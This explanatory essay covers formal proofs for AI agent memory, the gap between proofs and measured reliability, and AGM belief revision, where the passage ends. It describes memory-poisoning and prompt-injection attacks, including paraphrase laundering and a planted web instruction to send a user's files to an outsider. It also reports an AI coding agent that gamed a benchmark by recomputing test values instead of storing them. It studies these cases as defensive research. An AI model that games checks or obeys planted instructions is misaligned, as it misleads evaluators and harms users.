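# Formal knowledge architectures with proven invariants for AI systems: what proofs can and cannot say about reliability

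## Invariants, proofs and measured reliability

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace its principled form to the program logics of Floyd, Hoare and Naur in the late 1960s, though Alan Turing's work contained similar ideas in the late 1940s. Engineers now use it on compilers, operating-system kernels and flight-control software. More recently, designers of AI systems have applied it to the structures that store those systems' knowledge. Such a structure may be a base of logical facts and rules, or the long-term memory of an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or making a payment). The designers prove that some property of the structure always holds, whatever enters it.

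Reliability, by contrast, is how often the running system fails in use, and people measure it by counting failures. A system with a correct proof can still fail every day. A small example can introduce the few concepts needed to explain how.

### States, steps and invariants

Take an assistant that pays someone's household bills and keeps notes in a memory store. Each record in the store has a text and a label, which reads either "trusted" or "untrusted". The user stands behind some records, because she typed them herself or approved them later. A record that she does not stand behind is an untrusted record, whatever its label may read. The store also keeps a log of actions. Only three operations can change anything:

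- *Write* adds a record. Text from the user gets the label "trusted", and she stands behind it. Text from anywhere else, such as a web page or an incoming email, gets "untrusted".
- *Relabel* changes a label. It raises a record to "trusted" when the user approves it, an explicit decision known as endorsement, and lowers the record to "untrusted" when she withdraws her backing.
- *Act* carries out an action, such as a payment, on the authority of one record. It goes ahead only if the label of that record reads "trusted", and it then adds a line to the log.

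A state is a complete snapshot of the store: every record, its label, whether the user stands behind it, and the log. A transition is a single write, relabel or act that takes the store from one state to the next. The initial states and the permitted transitions make up a formal model, a mathematical description that people can prove theorems about. An invariant is a property that holds in every state the system can reach. The invariant wanted here, called property I, is that no untrusted record authorises an action. More exactly, for every line in the log, the user stood behind the authorising record when the action occurred.

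No amount of watching could establish I, since the store may run forever. The usual route is induction. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, sets out three conditions on a helper property, Inv. Here Init describes the initial states, Next describes the transitions, and the prime marks the state after a step:

1. Init ⇒ Inv (Inv holds at the start);
2. Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′ (if Inv holds before a step, it holds after it);
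3. Inv ⇒ I (wherever Inv holds, so does the property of interest).

A property is an inductive invariant if it holds at the start and every step preserves it. Such a property always holds. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) calls these two conditions initiation and consecution.

The helper is necessary because the property people care about is seldom inductive by itself, and I is not. Suppose the log is empty and the store holds one record from a web page, which is labelled "trusted" although the user never approved it. I holds in this state because nothing has happened yet, but it fails after one act. Such a state is a counterexample to induction. *CIll* (2026) points out that if the property is an invariant, every such state must be unreachable. No sequence of writes and relabels produces the state described here, but condition 2 covers every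 state in which the property holds, reachable or not. We therefore add a second property, L: the user stands behind every record labelled "trusted". Inv is I and L together, and the proof takes four short steps.

At the start the store and the log are empty, so both properties hold trivially. Write adds a record that has both the user's backing and the label "trusted", or neither, so L still holds, and the log does not change. Relabel changes the backing and the label together, so L still holds. Earlier lines in the log concern what was true at the time, so the user's later change of mind does not affect them. Act goes ahead only if the record is labeled "trusted". By L, the user backs that record, so the new line in the log satisfies the log property.

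### Exhaustive checking and machine-checked proof

Even experts make mistakes in such arguments. Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, went back to three of his old specifications, each with an invariant he had believed to be inductive. A random search showed that none of the three invariants was inductive. Two kinds of tool guard against such mistakes.

A model checker explores states exhaustively, so TLC, the checker for TLA+, needs a bounded version of the system. *TLA Proofs* (2016) explains that the user usually gives each constant, such as the number of processes, a particular value and may also restrict which states the tool explores. For the memory store, the user might allow three slots, ignore the texts, and reduce the log to a single yes-or-no entry for whether an untrusted record has ever authorised an action. Each slot is then empty or in one of four conditions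 (backed or not, "trusted" or "untrusted"), which gives 5³ × 2 = 250 conceivable states. Starting from the empty store, the checker reaches 27 of them and finds no violation. I holds in 125 of the 250, and I and L together hold in 64. The 61 states where I holds but L does not are all counterexamples to induction, since each contains at least one record with a "trusted" label and no backing.

With 20 slots, the same store has about 3.5 billion reachable states. Testing whether a property is inductive is harder still, because the tool must start from every state in which the property holds, and TLC finds those by listing all states with values of the right type. Lamport counted about 16 trillion such states for one algorithm with three processes and numbers from 0 to 4. Checking an ordinary invariant on the same bounded system took a laptop only ten minutes.

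An exhaustive check is conclusive only for the bounded system it covers. If no violation occurs with three slots, one could still occur with four, unless a separate argument shows that the number of slots makes no difference. The same limit applies to real designs. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, checked a similar rule in all 3,270 reachable states of a three-slot formal model and left a fully mechanised proof for any number of slots to future work. A related technique, bounded model checking, limits the length of the runs that the tool explores. Urban and Miné note that it can find errors near the beginning of a run but cannot prove that there are none.

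A proof assistant removes the bound. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, one can state the theorem for any number of records and any finite sequence of operations, then supply the four-step argument above in a form that a computer checks line by line. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference* (2022) makes the same practical distinction: model checking can suffice for small finite systems, while the standard technique for systems of unlimited size is to find an inductive invariant. Coming up with an invariant such as L takes ingenuity.

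Such a proof still rests on things it does not check, which form its trusted base. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verified software, divides this base into three parts: formal models of system components, such as a description of the processor; components that have no formal model, such as the operating system; and the tools that check the proof. These tools can be very small. Proof assistants such as Lean pass every finished proof to a compact program called the kernel, and one research group reduced a proof checker for machine code to fewer than 2,700 lines. Errors in the elaborate software that helps people find proofs then do no harm, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

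A compiled program has a much larger trusted base than a theorem about it. *Trust*, an online guide for Lean users, lists what each depends on. The theorem depends on a sound logic, a correct kernel and a machine that runs the kernel faithfully. The compiled program also depends on the correctness of the Lean compiler, a C compiler and any hand-written replacements for parts of the Lean code.

A valid proof may prove the wrong thing. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. If a mistake in the definitions made "the user stands behind this record" true of every record, the kernel would still accept the theorem about the memory store, but the theorem would be worthless. The strictest procedure in the manual rebuilds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through independent checkers and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of its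 statement. Even then, the manual lists human error in that trusted copy among the remaining risks.

### How the running store fails while the invariant holds

If engineers implement the store as a real program and connect it to a real inbox, money can still be lost or misdirected in several ways, even though the theorem remains true.

A record can get the wrong label on arrival. For example, a faulty browser extension might paste the text of a web page into the user's message box. Write then receives the text through the user's channel and labels it "trusted", so a sentence on the page about sending the rent to a new account can authorise a payment. The formal model takes the source of each text as given, so no theorem about the model could reveal that the program has the source wrong. Louck therefore explicitly assumes that labels are correct when a record is written.

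The user can also approve a harmful record. Suppose a fraudulent invoice arrives by email and the system correctly labels it "untrusted". The user glances at it, mistakes it for the plumber's and approves it. Relabel and act then work exactly as defined, and the system pays the invoice. Designers can exclude this case only by assuming that it doesn't happen. *PerMIT* (2026), a memory design with machine-checked theorems, does this by assuming that users intend whatever they accept.

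The last fault is in the code. To save time, the program that implements act keeps its own copy of the labels and refreshes it every five minutes. The user approves an invoice, notices a wrong account number and withdraws her approval at 10:01. At 10:03 the program checks its copy, which still reads "trusted", and pays. In the formal model, by contrast, act reads the current label in the same step in which it pays.

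Even in a system without faults, the invariant has no bearing on whether a record is true. If the user swaps two digits when she types her landlord's account number, the record is trusted and the assistant pays a stranger, while a web page with the correct number remains untrusted. The proof does not use the text of any record, so all four steps would still hold if every text in the store were false.

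### Requirement, model and evaluation gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a framework that sorts failures of this kind. It has six elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder intent | What the people responsible want from the system | The right people get paid, and fraudsters do not |
| Requirements | The written version of that intent, also called the specification | No untrusted record authorises an action |
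| Real world | Everything that bears on the system in use | The inbox, the browser, the bank, the attackers |
| Environment model | The conditions that people assume when they check the system | Every text arrives with its true source; act reads the current label |
| Implementation | The code and its configuration | The program that pays the bills |
| Evaluator | The procedure that accepts or rejects the implementation | The Lean proof, and any tests |

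The evaluator passes or fails an implementation based only on the implementation, the requirements and the environment model, without access to intent or the real world. Krentsel and colleagues derive their gaps from this. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the specification covers. The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the world. The evaluation gap arises when the evaluator passes an implementation that violates its specification even under the stated assumptions, most often because tests missed a case.

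Their leading example comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), in which AI coding agents built key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about twelve rounds without progress, one store ran roughly six times faster. The gain surprised a reviewer, who read the code. The agent had worked out that the benchmark used a fixed formula to compute each test value from the key and a small seed. Its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. Every correctness check passed because the returned bytes were always right, even though the database did not store the values themselves.

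Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps here. The specification did not require the store to keep whatever values clients supply (a requirement gap), and the environment model contained only predictable values (a model gap). They argue that repairing one would leave the other open. That is debatable, because Liu and colleagues did require a read to return the last value written, and if the values are unpredictable, a store can only meet that requirement by keeping them in some form. The model gap would then be the more important of the two. A separate requirement to store values would still matter for cases such as surviving a restart. The repairs that Liu and colleagues recommend also cover such cases, since they add both hidden randomness in the test values and checks under restart and memory pressure.

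A proof would not have caught the trick, because the seed-keeping store provably returns the right answer on every read within an environment model where every value follows the formula. A sound proof, meaning one from a system that accepts only what follows from the premises, covers every execution that the environment model admits. It therefore closes the evaluation gap, provided that the trusted base is correct. But the specification and the environment model are premises of the proof, and no step in the derivation checks them against the user's wishes or the inbox. A more detailed environment model is still a premise, so the proof does not check it either.

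The failures of the memory store now have their places. The mislabelled web page belongs to the model gap, since the environment model had every text arriving with its true source. The approved invoice belongs to the requirement gap: the specification permits any payment that rests on an approved record, and the user wanted something narrower. (If the designers write down the assumption that approvals reflect intent, as *PerMIT* does, the same event becomes a breach of the environment model. The boundary depends partly on where people choose to record an assumption.)

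The outdated label shows an implementation gap, in which the object proved correct differs from the object that runs. Krentsel and colleagues count this as part of the model gap, because their environment model includes assumptions about the evaluator itself, including how source code maps to deployed behaviour. The Lean proof concerned an act that reads the current label, so anyone who accepts the program because of that proof assumes that the program also reads the current label. If the engineers had relied on tests of the program itself, and no test had withdrawn an approval just before a payment, the same bug would have been an evaluation gap.

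Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed for open and changing systems. They propose to keep revising the requirements and the environment model using evidence from deployment. They allow exceptions in bounded domains. For example, if people want only the right sum from an 8-bit adder for each of its 65,536 input pairs, under fixed rules of Boolean logic, both gaps can close for that property, though not for the adder's timing or heat. Their position paper gives illustrative cases but does not measure how often each gap leads to harm. A gap may never lead to harm, because the condition that would expose a fault may never occur in use.

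### Reliability as a failure probability

How often the condition occurs depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system encounters in use. Let D(x) be the share of situation x in that distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all situations, which is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its operational profile. From here on, reliability means this probability.

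The sum depends on both D and f, so the failure probability applies to a system in a particular setting. In the outdated-label example, suppose the same code, with the same theorem proved about it, runs in a household and in an accounts office. In the household, the user withdraws an approval shortly before a payment in one request out of 10,000. Half of those cases end in a wrong payment, so the failure probability is 1 in 20,000. In the accounts office, staff correct invoices all day and withdraw an approval shortly before a payment in one request out of 100. If half of those cases also end in a wrong payment, the failure probability is 1 in 200.

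People estimate the number from trials. The simplest case is also the most common one for a carefully built system: n independent trials drawn from the operational profile, and no failures. If the failure probability is p, a clean run of that kind has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the 95% upper limit. If the true failure probability were higher than that, a clean run of n trials would turn up less than one time in twenty. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To support a claim of one failure in a million at this level takes about three million trials without a single failure.

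The draws must be independent, because three thousand repetitions of the same ten requests provide far less evidence than three thousand separate draws. Somebody must also notice each failure, which may not happen when the failure is a payment to a plausible-looking account. The count starts again when the system changes, because a new language model or a new release of the code means a new f.

The limit also stops applying when the operational profile changes. If engineers test the bill-paying program on 3,000 household requests and its failure probability is 1 in 20,000, they have about an 86% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report a limit of 0.1%. An accounts office that buys the program relying on that figure could still see a failure rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, because a rare situation in which the program fails is a hundred times as frequent there. If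 no situation becomes more than c times as frequent, the limit carries over as c × 3/n, but here that is 10%, which is too weak to be much use. Even this limit is unavailable for situations that never occurred under the old profile.

An attacker is the extreme case because he chooses the inputs. If he discovers that a quick withdrawal of approval leads to a wrong payment, he will arrange it every time, even if it happens only once in 10,000 ordinary requests. The failure probability on his inputs may be close to 1, however many clean trials came before. An invariant has an advantage over any count of trials here because it covers every sequence of writes, relabels and acts, including those an attacker would pick, as long as its assumptions also hold against him.

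## Proofs about which stored information may cause an action

An invariant that holds whatever an attacker does is most useful where attackers can write to the store, as they can with an AI agent's long-term memory. The agent reads web pages, emails and tool outputs, saves notes on them, and may act on a note weeks later. Two designs from 2026 include theorems about what such notes can cause. Louck's TMA-NM, published in June, controls which memories may cause an action. The design in *PerMIT*, published in October, also controls which memories the agent can read.

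### Integrity levels, noninterference and endorsement

Both designs rest on older work in computer security. In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed protecting data from corruption by assigning data and programs to ordered levels of integrity. A program may not read data from a level below its own or write to a level above it. A milder variant lets the program read lower-level data but then lowers the program to that data's level. Both versions prevent low-integrity data from corrupting high-integrity data through a program that reads one and writes to the other.

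Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described a stricter property, noninterference, in 1982. They were concerned with secrets: whatever cleared users did, an uncleared user had to see the same outputs. The idea works for trust as well. Divide the state of a system into a trusted and an untrusted part, and write s₁ ≈ s₂ when two states agree on the trusted part. A system F has noninterference if, for every pair of starting states,

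s₁ ≈ s₂ ⇒ F(s₁) ≈ F(s₂).

Changing the untrusted data then changes nothing in the trusted part of the result.

Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, whereas property I of the bill-paying store concerned each run by itself. Suppose an email claims that the landlord has waived this month's rent, and the assistant pays the electricity bill but not the rent. Every payment in the log is still based on a record that the user stands behind, so I holds. But the assistant would have paid the rent if the email had been different, so noninterference fails.

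Strict noninterference would make an assistant useless for much of its work, because users want it to act on outside information. If it pays a plumber's invoice, for example, the payment depends on an email. Endorsement is the standard exception, and the difficulty is deciding who may grant it. In 2017, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden proposed nonmalleable information flow control, under which only a trusted party may endorse data, and an attacker who controls only untrusted data must not be able to cause a change of authority. The integrity policy that David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987 contains a similar commercial rule, which requires different people to carry out different parts of a sensitive transaction.

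### How TMA-NM assigns authority

Louck starts from the ways an untrusted memory can come to look trustworthy. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, so that the note reads like its own work. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied. Several planted items may agree with one another and pass for independent confirmation. Louck calls all of these laundering. Some defences judge a memory by its wording, and others by a recorded link to its source, which a summary can break, but an attacker can alter either kind of evidence.

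TMA-NM therefore ties a memory's authority to its origin and ignores its wording. When a memory enters the store, a monitor (software outside the language model) records the channel it came through and assigns it a class. Text from outside gets "none", the agent's own notes get "inform", and text from the user or a trusted tool gets "act". Distrust spreads to anything derived from untrusted text, much as in the milder variant of Biba's rule, so a note the agent bases on an untrusted page is also untrusted, however harmless it reads. The monitor cannot look inside a tool, so it trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on an approved list and everything that went into the call was trusted.

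When the agent proposes a consequential action, the gate takes its security-relevant value, such as the payee, and runs through four rules in order:

1. If no untrusted memory pushed that value, the gate allows the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted parties vouch for the value, for example a company's supplier register and its bank, the gate allows the action.
3. If the user has freshly authorised this exact action, the gate allows it and uses up the authorisation.
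4. Otherwise the gate refuses.

The authorisation in rule 3 is a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time number and the time. If the payee changes after the user agrees, the token is void. A log records every verdict, with cryptographic links that reveal later edits, but enforcement does not depend on the log.

Louck describes the goal as a guarantee that no untrusted item *causes* a consequential action without corroboration or authorisation. Rule 1 is narrower because it tests only where a value came from. Suppose an untrusted note claims that every bill is overdue but names no payee. The agent might then choose a payee from the user's own records and pay them a second time. The rule allows this payment because no untrusted memory supplied the payee. An invariant about the source of values does not cover this case, just as it did not cover the unpaid rent.

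### Three theorems about a small formal model

Louck wrote the design in TLA+ and included an adversary who can launder untrusted items. The security property, Sec, is that no item of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action unless k independent trusted parties have elevated the item or the user has freshly authorised that action. All three theorems concern a formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2. The model checker TLC explored all of the model's states.

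- **T1, insufficiency.** Any gate that decides from content, or from a source link derivable from content, is malleable and can reach a state that violates Sec. A gate is malleable if some laundering step raises an item's authority without consent. The counterexample from TLC has three steps: an untrusted item enters the store, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
- **T2, necessity.** Without the binding of authority to origin at write time, the formal model reaches a state that violates Sec.
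- **T3, sufficiency.** The gate that binds authority to origin, and elevates only through k independent trusted parties or a fresh user authorisation, is not malleable. It satisfies Sec in all 3,270 reachable states.

T1 and T2 establish less than their names suggest. T1 covers every rule of a certain kind, but each run of TLC tests only one gate rule, selected by a constant in the TLA+ text. Taken literally, T1 is also too broad, because a gate that refuses every action trivially decides from content, yet nobody can launder anything past it and it never violates Sec. The part of T1 that holds is a trade-off, which needs no model checker. If laundering can make an untrusted item look exactly like a legitimate one, a gate that decides only from appearance must treat the two alike, so it either lets the attack through or blocks the legitimate item.

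T2 has a similar limit. It shows that this design fails without write-time labels, but not whether a different design could work without them. T3 is the result that matters to anyone who wants to run TMA-NM, and the enumeration proves it for three slots.

### From three slots to any number

A real memory may hold thousands of items. To get beyond three, Louck defines an inductive invariant, IndInv, with four parts that must all hold:

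- every variable has a value of the right type;
- the state names an acting slot exactly when an action has occurred;
- that slot is not empty;
- Sec holds.

TLC started from every three-slot state that satisfies IndInv and confirmed that each single step preserves it. Louck then goes through the steps by hand. Writing fills only an empty slot, so it cannot change the slot that acted. Paraphrasing changes only the wording and the source link, which the gate never reads. Elevation requires two independent trusted parties. A slot can act only if it meets the gate's condition, which is the security property itself applied to that slot. Because this reasoning doesn't refer to the number of slots or sessions, Louck concludes that every step preserves IndInv for any number of either.

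That last inference is a hand argument. For three slots, TLC checked that IndInv holds in the initial state and that each step preserves it. A person then judged that nothing in the reasoning depends on there being three slots. Louck openly distinguishes the machine check from the hand argument.

The hand argument is short and probably right, partly because there is so little to prove. The bill-paying store needed the helper property L because its *act* read a label, while property I was about the user's backing. In TMA-NM's formal model, the gate and the security property both depend on the origin, so the proof needs no helper property to connect them.

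The formal model is simple, but it leaves out some of the hard work of determining where information came from. As Louck describes it, the paraphrase step changes an item's wording and link but keeps its origin. When a running agent summarises three web pages, however, it creates a new record, and the monitor has to work out that record's origin from what the agent had read. Louck acknowledges that tracing a value requires extra machinery when nobody can see which memory the agent used, and that one of the supporting experiments relied on text matching that a determined attacker could evade. The boundary rule also does not catch a value that the agent assembles in its own reasoning from several untrusted fragments.

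Louck exhaustively checked the real monitor on 120 configurations for the action rule and 64 sets of corroborating parties for the elevation rule. This check covers the gate's decisions on those inputs, but not the channels that supply the labels.

Louck's abstract presents a machine-checked separation theorem with three claims: no defence based on content or lineage is sound under laundering, write-time origin binding is necessary, and origin-bound authority with gated elevation is sufficient. In the body of the paper, Louck restricts all three claims to three slots, two sessions and a threshold of two, and qualifies the necessity claim with the words "within the model". The abstract omits these bounds, so someone who read only the abstract would take the claims for theorems about agent memory in general.

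### Handles and the confirmation gate

*PerMIT* is closer to Biba's original rule because it stops the agent from reading untrusted memory at all. It uses two language models: a protected agent that plans and calls tools but receives only trusted text, and a quarantined reader that can search the whole store but has no tools. The harness, ordinary software between the two models, carries out every memory operation and labels every stored block. It labels text the user types as "typed", and labels pasted text, all tool outputs and all the reader's summaries as untrusted. Nothing can change a block once the harness has written it.

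The agent has seven memory operations: writing a note, recalling a block, searching untrusted memory, asking the reader for a summary, displaying something, requesting a confirmation and deleting a block. When an operation involves untrusted text, the agent gets a handle, a token such as h₃ that stands for the text without revealing it. The agent can pass the handle to a tool. The confirmation gate then shows the user the exact text, its source and the tool that would receive it. If she accepts, the harness stores a new copy labelled "confirmed" for that tool. The agent can read this copy from then on, but the original stays untrusted.

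A handle can convey information even when the agent cannot see its contents. If a search returned a handle only when it found something, an attacker could steer the agent by planting or withholding a match. The harness therefore returns the same handle whether the search finds ten items, finds none or crashes. It numbers handles by the agent's own operations. It also numbers trusted and untrusted blocks in separate sequences, so an attacker who adds blocks does not change any number the agent can see. Apart from the user's typed commands, the agent receives only acknowledgements, handles, fixed failure notices, accept or reject decisions, and the exact text of trusted blocks.

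*PerMIT* traces an attack that lies dormant between two sessions.

| Step | What happens | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user types her dentist's name and phone number | The typed text |
| 2 | The agent looks the dentist up on the web; one result contains a planted instruction to send the user's files to an outsider | An acknowledgement |
| 3 | The agent asks the reader for a summary of its notes on the dentist | Handle h₂ |
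| 4 | In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to her sister, and types the address | The typed text |
| 5 | The agent searches untrusted memory for the number | Handle h₃ |
| 6 | The agent calls the email tool with the address and h₃; the gate displays the text behind h₃ | A decision, and an acknowledgement if the email goes out |

The address passes without a question because the user typed it. The handle triggers the gate, even if the hidden text matches something she typed before. If the text is the planted instruction and she rejects it, no email goes out, and the agent receives only her refusal. If it is the phone number and she accepts, the email goes out with exactly the text she was shown.

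### Action Integrity

The first of the two theorems in *PerMIT* concerns sensitive tools, those with outside effects, such as email or payments. In every run from a well-formed start, under any attack, each argument that reaches such a tool is either text the user typed or text that she accepted for that tool, byte for byte, at the time of the call or earlier. In the trace, the user typed the sister's address and accepted the phone number. The planted instruction can reach the email tool only if someone accepts it.

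The proof is by induction, using a helper invariant similar to L. The invariant requires that the contents of every typed block occur in the user's actual input, that every confirmed block have a matching acceptance on record, and that every past sensitive call meet the theorem's condition. Each kind of step preserves the invariant. A new untrusted block carries no authority. A note written by the agent becomes readable, but no sensitive tool can use it without a confirmation. An acceptance creates the confirmed copy and its record together. A sensitive call can then depend only on typed text, text confirmed earlier for that tool, or a new acceptance.

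The theorem assumes a "well-formed start", so it applies to an imported store only if the store includes its approval records. Suppose an administrator moves a user's memories over from another system and imports a block marked as confirmed for the payment tool, without any record of who confirmed it. The agent could use that block immediately, although no acceptance exists.

Under the theorem, an acceptance may also be narrower in some ways and broader in others than a user might expect. It covers only one value at one tool, but it does not fix the argument's position, the task, the purpose, the time or the other arguments. If the user approves an account number for the payment tool in March, the agent may use it for a different payment in July without asking about the account again. TMA-NM's single-use token would not allow that, but the user would have to answer questions more often. Under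 *PerMIT*, approvals remain in force even after a call is cancelled. If the user accepts the account number and then rejects the amount, no payment goes out, but the account number remains approved, and the display has to show this.

The rules are looser for tools that only read data. In the basic design, the agent may send them any text it can read, so a phone number the user confirmed for an email may later appear in a web search. An optional setting prevents this by requiring approval for each such tool as well. With or without this setting, the theorem covers the arguments of a call, not the agent's decision to make it.

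### Reasoning Integrity

The second theorem covers that decision, with a weakened form of noninterference. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, of the same length. They start from the same trusted memory and history, with the same typed input and the same random draws, and events arrive on the same schedule. The untrusted text may differ completely. *PerMIT* states that

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

DT, the display transcript, is the complete record of the untrusted text the system showed the user and of her decisions. B is the agent's behaviour, including its operations, its tool calls and the replies it receives.

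In the trace, the agent receives the same inputs through step 5 whether the web page contains the planted instruction or is clean, so it takes the same actions. At step 6, the display lists candidate texts for h₃. If the planted text is not among them, and the user sees the same list and accepts the same number in both cases, the transcripts match. The agent then behaves identically in both cases, so the planted instruction has no effect on it.

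The theorem guarantees that, with everything else equal, untrusted text cannot change the agent's behaviour without also changing the display record. The email about the waived rent would have to pass through the gate before the agent could read it, so anyone who later asked why the rent was late could find the approval in the log. If the planted text does appear in the display record, even as a preview that the user ignores, the transcripts differ and the theorem does not cover the rest of the run.

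The proof's inductive invariant is that both runs have the same trusted memory, history, used-up random draws and transcript so far. The proof treats the agent as an arbitrary function of what it has seen and of the random draws, so both copies choose the same next operation. If that operation displays nothing, the reply is the same in both runs. If it displays something, the display and the decision must also match at this step because the full transcripts are equal, and the harness releases the same text to both copies. Because the agent can be any function, the argument needs no assumption about how the language model was trained or how well it resists manipulation.

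An invariant of single runs, such as Sec, does not yield a result of this kind. *PerMIT* makes this point about TMA-NM and adds that the limitation does not come from model checkers. A checker can explore two copies of a system side by side as one larger system, where a property of pairs of runs becomes an ordinary invariant, but this requires a separate formal model and proof.

Neither theorem covers timing. The replies contain no clock, so in the formal model the agent cannot react to a tool that answers slowly.

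### What Lean checked and what remains on paper

The Lean proofs for *PerMIT* cover an executable version of the single-user interface, for runs of any length and for any agent, without TLC's bound of three slots. Lean checked Action Integrity for runs that start from an empty trusted store or from any state that satisfies the helper property, and Reasoning Integrity for pairs of runs that start from an empty or a shared trusted store. The main theorems depend on two of Lean's standard axioms and contain no placeholders for missing proofs.

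Several parts of the single-user design still rest on written proofs:

- **Batches.** The agent can apply a tool to every item in a collection after one joint review, page by page. Lean checked the review by itself, but not its place in a full run.
- **Approvals from cancelled calls.** The rule that an accepted value stays approved when the user rejects a later one has only a paper proof.
- **Starts in mid-run.** Lean compares runs that begin with an empty history. The extension to two runs that already match at some later point is on paper.
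- **Surroundings that react.** In Lean, fixed functions supply the tool outputs and the decisions according to the number of the event. Real users and attackers respond to what has happened so far, and a written argument reduces their case to the fixed functions.

Of these, the approvals from cancelled calls affect payments most directly, because they create lasting authority when the user has refused the transaction. *PerMIT* also relies on paper proofs alone for its rules on sharing memories among users, including a bound on the chance that a harmful entry spreads.

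The Lean version also departs from the written specification in places. If the agent passes a whole collection directly to a tool, the specification requires a batch review of every item, whereas the Lean version returns one selected item. The Lean version also records additional information about what the user selected. A supplement to *PerMIT* lists ten modelling differences, along with errors in the specification found during the Lean work. Those corrections are a good reason to mechanise proofs and to treat the parts not yet mechanised with some caution. The files needed to replay the proofs are due for release with the code and are available only on request until then.

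### Who has to make the assumptions true

Both papers list the conditions their theorems depend on. The theorems do not cover how to meet those conditions, so particular people and components must make them hold.

| Assumption | In TMA-NM | In *PerMIT* | Who or what must make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct origin labels | The monitor knows the true channel of every item | The harness can tell typed text from pasted text and tool output | The engineers who build and authenticate the channels |
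| Faithful displays | The attacker does not control the channel through which the user authorises actions | The gate shows exactly the text that will reach the tool | The display software |
| Immutable blocks | No step changes an item's recorded origin | No step changes a block's text, label or approved tools | The storage software, and whoever can bypass it |
| Sound approvals | The user means what she authorises; the corroborating parties are independent and trustworthy | Whoever accepts a value wants exactly that value for that tool | The user or an automated verifier; the administrators who choose the corroborating parties |
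| Correct tool lists | Only reliable tools are on the approved list | Every tool with outside effects is on the sensitive list | The people who configure the system |

Labels based on channels cannot show where a user got the information they typed, and better engineering cannot remove this limit. If a user receives a fraudulent letter and types its account number into the assistant, the number is correctly labeled as typed text, so Action Integrity allows it to reach the payment tool without confirmation. Reasoning Integrity does not help either, because it compares only runs in which the user types the same things. An attacker who can persuade the user outside the system therefore does not need to bypass the gate.

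The independence of corroborating parties is hard to verify from inside the system. Louck requires them to have distinct cryptographic identities, separate administrations and no common source of data. The monitor can compare the administrative domains on record, but it cannot detect when two supplier registers copy from the same directory. A single error in that directory would then count as two confirmations.

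Sound approval is the most demanding requirement in *PerMIT*, though only Action Integrity depends on it. Reasoning Integrity holds even if the user accepts everything, because it requires only that the display record her decisions. Sound approval is harder to meet with batches, where accepting a page has to mean that the user wants every item on it. She may delegate approval to a second language model, but the theorem does not establish that this model judges well. The design reduces every attack through untrusted memory to one visible decision, but the proof does not cover the quality of that decision.

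Even with a perfect approver, the store could still contain false information, as the bill-paying store could. *PerMIT* states, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness." If the dentist changes her number and the user types the new one as well, the store holds both as trusted text. Neither theorem establishes which number is current, and neither design requires the system to detect the conflict.

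## Proofs about consistency and revision of stored beliefs

A store may hold two phone numbers for one dentist, both correctly labelled as trusted. Handling this requires invariants about how claims relate, such as whether they conflict and which to remove when a new one arrives. Logicians worked on these problems for decades before anyone built an agent memory, and some designers now offer proofs that their stores meet the conditions that came from that work.

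The most basic guarantee is soundness, which a program that reasons over a knowledge base needs as much as a proof system does. Suppose the bill-paying assistant has the first two lines below and derives the third:

1. Every firm on the approved register carries insurance.
2. Hollis Plumbing is on the approved register.
3. Therefore Hollis Plumbing carries insurance.

The step is valid. But if Hollis let its policy lapse in June, line 1 is false and so is line 3. The soundness theorem still holds, because it guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true.

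Contradictory premises do more damage, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every claim. If the base also held "Hollis Plumbing carries no insurance", a sound reasoner could conclude that the rent is due twice a week. Designers therefore want the base to stay consistent as it changes.

### The AGM postulates

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published conditions for rational changes of belief, known as the AGM postulates after their initials. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the three AGM operations. Expansion adds a claim and removes nothing, contraction removes a claim, and revision adds a claim while removing whatever conflicts with it.

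In the original theory, beliefs form a set K that contains all its logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). The notation K + A means expansion by a claim A, K ÷ A means contraction and K ∗ A means revision. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| K∗1 Closure | The result contains all its consequences | K ∗ A = Cn(K ∗ A) |
| K∗2 Success | The result contains the new claim | A ∈ K ∗ A |
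| K∗3 Inclusion | Revision adds nothing that plain expansion would not add | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A |
| K∗4 Vacuity | If A conflicts with nothing, every old belief stays | If ¬A ∉ K, then K + A ⊆ K ∗ A |
| K∗5 Consistency | The result is consistent unless A contradicts itself | If A is consistent, so is K ∗ A |
| K∗6 Extensionality | Equivalent claims give the same result | If Cn({A}) = Cn({B}), then K ∗ A = K ∗ B |
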